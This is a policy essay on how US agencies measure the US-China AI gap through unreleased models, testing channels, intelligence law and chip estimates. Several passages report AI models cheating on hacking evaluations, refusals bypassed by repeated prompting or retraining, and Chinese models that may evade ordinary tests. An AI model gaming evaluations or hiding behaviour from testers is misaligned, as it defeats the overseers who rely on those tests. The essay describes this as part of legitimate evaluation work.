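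The White House set up new contacts with AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and deals with AI companies, among others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, Fortune, 2026). Clayton now oversees the agencies that assess China and also leads the government's dealings with American laboratories.

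### The cryptography disclosure

One such exchange became public on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

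Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three days earlier the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office had publicly warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat," but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger after the warnings. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government had known.

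Officials can therefore learn about an unreleased model's abilities before the public does. The case is less informative about the formal channels, because the companies did not reveal whether they used the new scheme, their agreements with CAISI or a phone call. They also reported a specific danger rather than the models' general abilities. If a model had made an equally large advance in chip design, its developer would have had no such reason to alert officials.

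Still, the disclosure shows how knowledge of American models could help analysts interpret foreign behaviour. Suppose Chinese regulators suddenly told banks to stop using a particular encryption algorithm. An analyst who knew that American models had found a flaw in it would suspect that a Chinese model had found the flaw too. Knowing how capable the American models were would also give the analyst a rough idea of how capable the Chinese model might be. Someone without this knowledge could easily take the instruction for routine modernisation. The companies made a similar point in their statement, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs."

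### What these channels miss

A laboratory that keeps a model for its own use may never have a reason to show it to anyone. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, so the 30-day period before release would never have begun. The company could have submitted the model voluntarily, because developers can submit models still under development, but the order did not require it to. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping all future frontier models internal. If the companies did that, officials could be left unable to see any of the domestic frontier unless the companies agreed to a different arrangement.

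The NSA's test also covers only hacking, and a model's hacking ability is a poor guide to its other abilities. But unreleased models seem to distort the comparison with foreign AI most in hacking, so hacking is probably the right subject to test if the government can test only one.

Most of the facts that would have helped to explain DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are not test scores at all.

| American fact | What it helps an analyst judge | Channel known to supply it |
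|---|---|---|
| Scores of an unreleased model | How much capability the public comparison misses | CAISI's tests and the NSA's benchmark, if the developer agrees |
| Date the model first worked | The American release delay | None |
| Cost of training | Whether a cheap Chinese model is surprising | None |
| Unpublished methods | Whether a Chinese method is new | None |
| Records of suspicious users | Whether a Chinese developer distilled American models | Companies' own reports |

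Some of this may come out during testing. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about how they designed their models and what data they used. But an evaluator looking for dangers has little reason to ask what a model cost.

Companies could easily supply the date each model began working. If they also supplied each model's scores on a common benchmark, an agency could estimate the American release delay without access to the models.

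The government once required companies to disclose more. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on models they were training with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including the results of safety tests. Because the requirement applied once training began, a company could not avoid it by keeping a model internal. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but it had not finished the rule when Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 reportedly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the same threshold would now miss them.

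California has a narrower rule, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The rule covers models that a company never releases, but the office has no part in judging China's AI progress.

### Legal limits on collection

If a laboratory doesn't disclose its work, an intelligence agency cannot freely investigate it. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any police, subpoena or internal security powers. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and which remains in force as amended, allows agencies to collect information about "United States persons" only in certain categories and under rules that the attorney general has approved. The term includes companies incorporated in the United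 States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them, so it covers Anthropic and OpenAI.

One category is information that a company consents to give. Another is foreign intelligence, meaning information about the abilities, intentions and activities of foreign governments, organisations and people. Evidence that DeepSeek employees queried OpenAI's models through disguised accounts would fit that definition, but the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not obviously fit it, even if it might help analysts understand DeepSeek's costs.

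Electronic surveillance has stricter rules. To target an American company's communications inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally needs a court order based on probable cause that the company is a foreign power or an agent of one. An agency may still find an American laboratory mentioned in an intercepted Chinese message. Before circulating the report, it usually replaces the laboratory's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. company", and readers who need the name must ask for it. An analyst could therefore learn that a Chinese developer had stolen a model but not which laboratory it came from.

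Many of these limits followed investigations in the 1970s that exposed abuses, some of which had relied on companies' voluntary help. In Project Shamrock, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams for about 30 years.

The law restricts spying more than asking, so CIA analysts comparing American and Chinese AI could read the same test results as CAISI if the companies agreed. The terms of that agreement may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's access comes with confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements. If those requirements limit the results to cybersecurity, officials cannot pass them to someone measuring the gap with China. Outsiders don't know whether the requirements go that far, because the White House has kept the scheme secret.

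### Who receives the results

CAISI works with at least one intelligence agency. In November 2024, its predecessor formed a task force called TRAINS to test AI models for national security risks. The NSA was a founding member, along with parts of the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and others. The founding list did not include the CIA or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

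Later instructions went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told CAISI to work with the intelligence agencies on evaluating AI. The AI Action Plan, published the next month, called on the intelligence agencies, CAISI and others to collect and share intelligence on important foreign AI projects. It also asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep updating a joint comparison of how far the national security organisations of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI. The comparison would be close to a net assessment of adoption, but it would not require anyone to compare each side's best models.

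These instructions allow an analyst who learns when Moonshot first had a working model to compare findings with a tester at CAISI who has seen its American equivalent. No public record shows how often this happens.

Analysts who judge Chinese AI may not learn about unreleased American models, even with the NSA involved. The benchmark is mainly part of the agency's work protecting networks, and an employee who tests American models may rarely meet the colleagues who read intercepted Chinese messages. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton's task force might make up for that, but it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and what a company tells Clayton in confidence may not reach an analyst writing about China.

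CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Reporting there might get CAISI's findings to policymakers faster, but it could also make it harder to tell a president who has boasted of leading China that the lead is small.

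### What the agencies say about the gap

In its 2025 threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 edition called China the most capable competitor. Both judgements imply an American lead, but neither gives its size in months. American intelligence agencies keep most of their supporting evidence for classified reports, so the public cannot tell whether they counted unreleased American models.

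Passages in two other official documents assume an American lead without comparing any models. The White House order attributes the lead to the talent and innovation of American industry. The December 2 statement on cryptography, which the NSA published with CISA and the White House's cyber office, says the United States has "long led the world" in advanced technologies.

The best-documented official figure comes from CAISI, which is outside the intelligence community and compares mostly released models. Classified estimates may be much more detailed and may also draw on unreleased models.

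### Objections to wider access

One objection to the government collecting AI secrets is that it would attract spies. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems could become a target. Federal agencies have lost sensitive data before. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. A year later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools apparently stolen from the NSA.

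People who want wider access can reply that spies already target the laboratories, and that an agency measuring the gap needs only dates and scores. That reply is good for the measurement claim but weaker for the interpretation claim, because an analyst judging whether a Chinese method is new needs a list of the methods that American laboratories have kept secret. A Chinese developer who obtained that list could skip years of failed experiments.

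Companies also worry about their competitors. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) advises them to consider the risks to intellectual property before joining the scheme, and warns that they could come to feel obliged to accept its voluntary terms. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, but prosecuting them does not restore the secrecy. Companies may also fear that a competitor will have influence in government. Elon Musk spent the first months of 2025 as a senior adviser to Trump while running xAI.

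An agency could reduce this risk by keeping each company's data within a small team and reporting only national figures. An analyst correcting the public gap needs to know when the first American laboratory reached a given level, but not which one it was.

Voluntary access also depends on trust, which the Pentagon and Anthropic have largely lost. Anthropic wanted the government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California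 had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so Anthropic would be showing its strongest models to an agency of the department that had blacklisted it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration had also made Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that fears losing a product has a reason to tell officials less about what its models can do.

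Anthropic reported the weaknesses in cryptography despite its dispute with the Pentagon. Evidently, a company on bad terms with the government may still volunteer information when the danger is serious enough. It may be less willing to share routine facts, such as a training date or a cost, because withholding them endangers no one.

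## What can be judged without knowing the domestic frontier

Training dates and costs would help an analyst compare the two countries' laboratories, but governments also ask many questions about Chinese AI that don't require this comparison. For example, whether a Chinese model can break into a hospital's network depends on the model and the hospital's defences, not on how good American laboratories' unreleased models are.

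### Sorting the questions

| Question | What the answer depends on | Needs the domestic frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a Chinese model break into a particular network? | The model and the network's defences | No |
| Can it help someone build a weapon? | The model, and what that person could do without it | No |
| How far do released Chinese models trail released American ones? | Public models from both countries | No |
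| How much computing power does China have? | Chip sales, smuggling, production and rental | No |
| Is a Chinese training method new? | Methods that American laboratories have not published | Yes |
| How far apart are the two countries' best models? | Unreleased models on both sides | Yes |
| When will China match an ability that only an unreleased American model has? | That model, and China's rate of progress | Yes |

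*Red Lines* argues that governments should concentrate on what Chinese models can do, not on how far behind they are. Its author, Daniel Remler, thinks rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

Some of the questions marked "No" still involve a comparison, but only with things anyone can get. To find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, researchers can give it to one group of volunteers, give another group only a search engine, and have experts grade both groups' plans. The model adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. They can't get it from an unreleased American model, so such a model doesn't belong in the test.

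American AI can still affect the answer by changing the defences. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, access to Mythos Preview helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese model that could have attacked the browser in March might have failed in May. An analyst would need to know about the repairs, but not about the model that found the bugs.

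### Testing a model directly

The most direct method is to download an open-weight model, give it the tools an attacker would have and record how far it gets. If it refuses a task, testers ask again or train it to stop refusing, as a criminal could.

UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts got around this. The institute also estimated that one full attempt on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro is a worse hacker, but someone could buy about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus, a difference that a lag in months would not show.

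Direct tests can overstate or understate the danger. Simulated networks often have no human defenders, as in the test of Kimi K3, so attacks look easier than they would be on a real network. Models also cheat, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Tests can understate the danger because testers may not get the best out of an unfamiliar model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Remler wants the Energy Department to run classified tests designed to find such behaviour.

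The Commerce Department's assessments are also slow. By June 2026 it had published only three on Chinese models, and Remler says all of them came weeks or months late. He wants the department to publish within 72 hours of a model's release.

The method could also stop working if laboratories stop releasing their models' weights, because testers would then depend on the developer's servers, and the developer could block their accounts. According to Anthropic's essay, Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open weights and keeping their best models proprietary.

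### Counting China's chips

An analyst who cannot test China's unreleased models can still estimate how much computing power China has to train them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of chips. It converts each chip into H100 equivalents by dividing its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. For example, Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, each about 15% as fast as an H100, so they count as 224,000 H100s.

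| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | How many early A100 chips went to China |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | How much of it nobody detects |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's |
| Rental of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Who the cloud companies' customers are |
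| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The low and high ends of the range for the total are roughly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. This range is probably too wide, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million would be more realistic.

Multiplying two of Epoch AI's estimates gives a rough figure for the United States. ChinaTalk cites Epoch for a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, which would be 14.4 million H100 equivalents. That is about five times as much as China can use, or three to eight times as much across ChinaTalk's range for China. The ratio is approximate because the two Epoch figures come from different months of a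 fast-growing market and China may be renting some of the American chips.

China's share of the world total depends on what you count. It is about 14% with chips rented abroad and 9% without them, which is close to the 10% that Epoch AI finds from customs and production data. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives just over 5%, because it counts only chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones. Someone who wants China to look weak or strong can pick the figure that suits them and still quote it accurately.

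Some of the inputs, such as the smuggling estimate, rest on little evidence. When prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. If every allegation is true, the real total is about 375,000 if 80% of smuggling comes to light, and 3 million if only 10% does. Epoch also estimated the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each sold, then combined the two methods into a central figure of 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using that figure in place of ChinaTalk's would raise China's total to only about 3.1 million.

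Trade records are another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Satellite pictures can confirm individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from bare ground in October 2023. The analysts count the cooling towers, estimate how much heat the towers can remove, and work out from that how much power the chips can draw. Blurred fans indicate that a building is running. By August 2026 they estimated 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 3% of ChinaTalk's total for China. The pictures do not show which chips are inside or what they are doing.

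A second article from ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their known work, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished, though the second acknowledged that their errors might happen to match. Federal Reserve staff were more cautious in a February note, treating their figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because China's data are so opaque (Federal Reserve, 2026).

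These estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. Nvidia should ship about 23 million in the same year. Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. An analyst can follow that shortage by tracking suppliers and factory equipment, without knowing anything about AI models.

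A country's total computing power still doesn't show what any one laboratory can train. Chinese companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and several laboratories share the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI alone at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. That is 60% of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China.

None of this requires knowledge of unreleased American models. But the largest source in ChinaTalk's table, renting chips abroad, is uncertain partly because the four biggest American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms. Chinese laboratories now appear able to use rented chips for large training runs, which ChinaTalk had doubted because of the distance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips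 in Thailand. If so, the American government could learn more about China's computing power from cloud companies' customer lists than from any laboratory's test scores.

### Papers, hiring and spying

Chinese laboratories publish a lot. Analysts can read their technical papers, check whether the reported chip hours fit the size of the model, and follow who joins or leaves a team. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) combined model rankings with evidence on funding, talent, patents and chips. It counted 643 papers from Tsinghua University at a leading AI conference between 2021 and 2024, more than from any other institution. That count is good evidence of a strong supply of researchers, but analysts can learn little from it about any one model. The report based its estimate that China was three to six months behind the US on public rankings, expert assessments and benchmarks.

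Published claims can also be false or exaggerated, so analysts compare them with what they know about the hardware. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* makes this comparison for a leaked DeepSeek transcript and for the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. A laboratory that publishes nothing leaves much less to check, though job advertisements and staff departures may show that it has started a new project.

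Espionage is the only one of these methods that could reveal a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model while the laboratory was still hiding it. An employee might tell an agency when the model first worked and how it scored on tests, and a stolen copy would let American testers examine it as they would an open-weight model. As in the Cold War, a source may exaggerate or be working for the other side, and a score from a private test means little to someone who has never seen the test. The public cannot judge how well American spying on Chinese laboratories works. The House report has a classified annex, so at least some of the government's evidence about Chinese AI is secret.

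### China's secrets as the larger unknown

These methods suggest a serious objection to the claim: if most of the uncertainty is on the Chinese side, learning more about American laboratories would hardly improve the comparison. American officials can call Anthropic, and Nvidia reports its sales to shareholders. Officials have no such access to DeepSeek, and estimates of China's chips differ by more than a factor of two.

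An example with invented numbers shows how strong the objection could be. Suppose the public gap is 8 months, American laboratories hold models back for 2 to 4 months, and Chinese laboratories hold theirs back for 0 to 8. The internal gap could then be 2 to 12 months. Learning that the American delay is exactly 3 months would narrow that range only to 3 to 11 months, while learning that the Chinese delay is exactly 2 months would narrow it to 8 to 10.

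The objection is probably right about where most of the missing information lies, but it assumes that the American delay is fairly well known. That was more plausible before Anthropic paused its releases with no fixed end date. Barnett and Scher also thought in 2025 that countries could probably see a fair amount of each other's AI projects, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips. They thought this visibility could disappear if laboratories change how they develop AI.

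The best reply is that facts about American laboratories help analysts interpret facts about China. The data centre at Horinger is a good example. At 81,000 H100 equivalents, it can perform about 8 × 10^19 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Suppose its chips reached 35% of that speed in practice, about the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3. A training run of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^19 × 0.35) ≈ 3.6 million seconds,

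or about 41 days. At 20%, which may be more realistic for Huawei's less mature software, it would take 72 days. An analyst who knew that most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly took fewer operations than that would see that a single Huawei site might be able to train a similar one in one or two months. One who thought such models needed ten times as much would conclude that the site was too small, because the same run would take more than a year. The satellite picture would be the same for both.

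Nobody has shown that Huawei trains frontier models at Horinger, and splitting one training run across the site's separate buildings could be difficult. A Chinese laboratory might need more or fewer operations than Anthropic, and an analyst who assumed they needed the same number would be mirror-imaging.

Familiarity with American laboratories can also help analysts know which signs to look for. The House report found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Someone who knew what data an American laboratory had bought before its models improved at hacking could recognise a similar order from a customer in Beijing, where an outsider might see only a purchase of computer science exercises.

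The reply succeeds, but as with DeepSeek's V3, the useful facts are about how American laboratories train their models rather than what their unreleased models can do. Former employees know many of these facts, and some are public.

### Countries without frontier laboratories

Britain is the best evidence that a government can judge Chinese AI without knowing its own country's best unreleased models. UK AISI has produced some of the best public measurements of how well Chinese models can hack, even though the leading Western laboratories are American or, like London-based Google DeepMind, American-owned. Most governments could not judge Chinese AI at all if they first had to know their own country's best unreleased models.

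The institute does this partly with foreign help. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI helped it test the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent by supplying versions that did not refuse requests and letting it read the reasoning of the model that monitored them. The institute also tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release and has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

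All this is voluntary. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in August 2026 AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law requiring tests. The institute had been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, reportedly after giving early access to American bodies but not to the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. If the institute made any comparison with China that month, it would have had to use an older American model.

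The American government can also cut off access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege the producing country can revoke within days, and recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

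Even when access works, the institute, like CAISI, has no known way to learn a model's cost or the date it first worked, or to find out about a model that a company keeps to itself. Britain can therefore measure the public gap and test for danger, but it cannot measure the internal gap.

Britain is an imperfect counterexample because it knows more about American models than most countries do. But a government with no such agreements could still download GLM-5.2, pay for a public American model and give both the same tests, which is enough to refute the unrestricted claim.

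### Which decisions depend on the gap

If the public gap is eight months, release delays could make the internal gap five months or 11 months. Finding out which is worth the effort only if the answer would change what officials do.

The case for export controls would be about the same whether China is five months behind or 11, because much of it rests on counts of chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the sale would add roughly as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates China can use now.

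Supporters and opponents of the controls could also fit either number to the policy they already favour. The number would be some evidence for someone undecided, because a gap of only five months despite a fivefold disadvantage in computing power would suggest that extra chips give a smaller lead than supporters think. But distillation could also explain the small gap, so officials would first need to know how much Chinese laboratories had copied. McGuire, who puts the gap at six to eight months, wants to cut off China's access to American computing power partly because distillation is so hard to stop.

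Defensive preparation depends somewhat more on the gap. UK AISI treats the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get similar tools. The public gap is the relevant one for ordinary criminals, who have to wait for a release, but the internal gap matters for Chinese state hackers, who might get an unreleased Chinese model.

Suppose an American laboratory's unreleased model gained a new hacking ability in December 2026. A Chinese laboratory would have the same ability in May 2027 if the internal gap were five months, and in November if it were 11 months. An electricity company that needed nine months to replace vulnerable equipment would finish in time only with the longer gap, but it should start at once either way. Knowing the gap would help it decide whether to pay for temporary protection, but someone would first have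 to tell it that the new ability existed.

The difference between a five-month and an 11-month lead matters most for decisions about the pace of American AI development. If every American laboratory stopped training for six months and China continued at its present rate, a five-month lead would become a one-month deficit, while an 11-month lead would shrink to five months. Anthropic warns in its essay that companies in a close race will feel pressure to skip safety measures and that governments will hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months and would benefit from the policies it recommends for getting one, but this does not change the calculation of how a pause would affect the lead.

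During an American pause, China might progress more slowly than it does now, because laboratories that rely on distillation would have fewer new American models to copy. Under the international halt that Barnett and Scher favour, both countries would stop, and the size of the gap would matter less. If the United States paused alone, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would leave it ahead whether the gap was five months or 11, even if every American laboratory joined in and lost the full six weeks. Officials would need to know which estimate was right only if they were considering a pause of more than five months.
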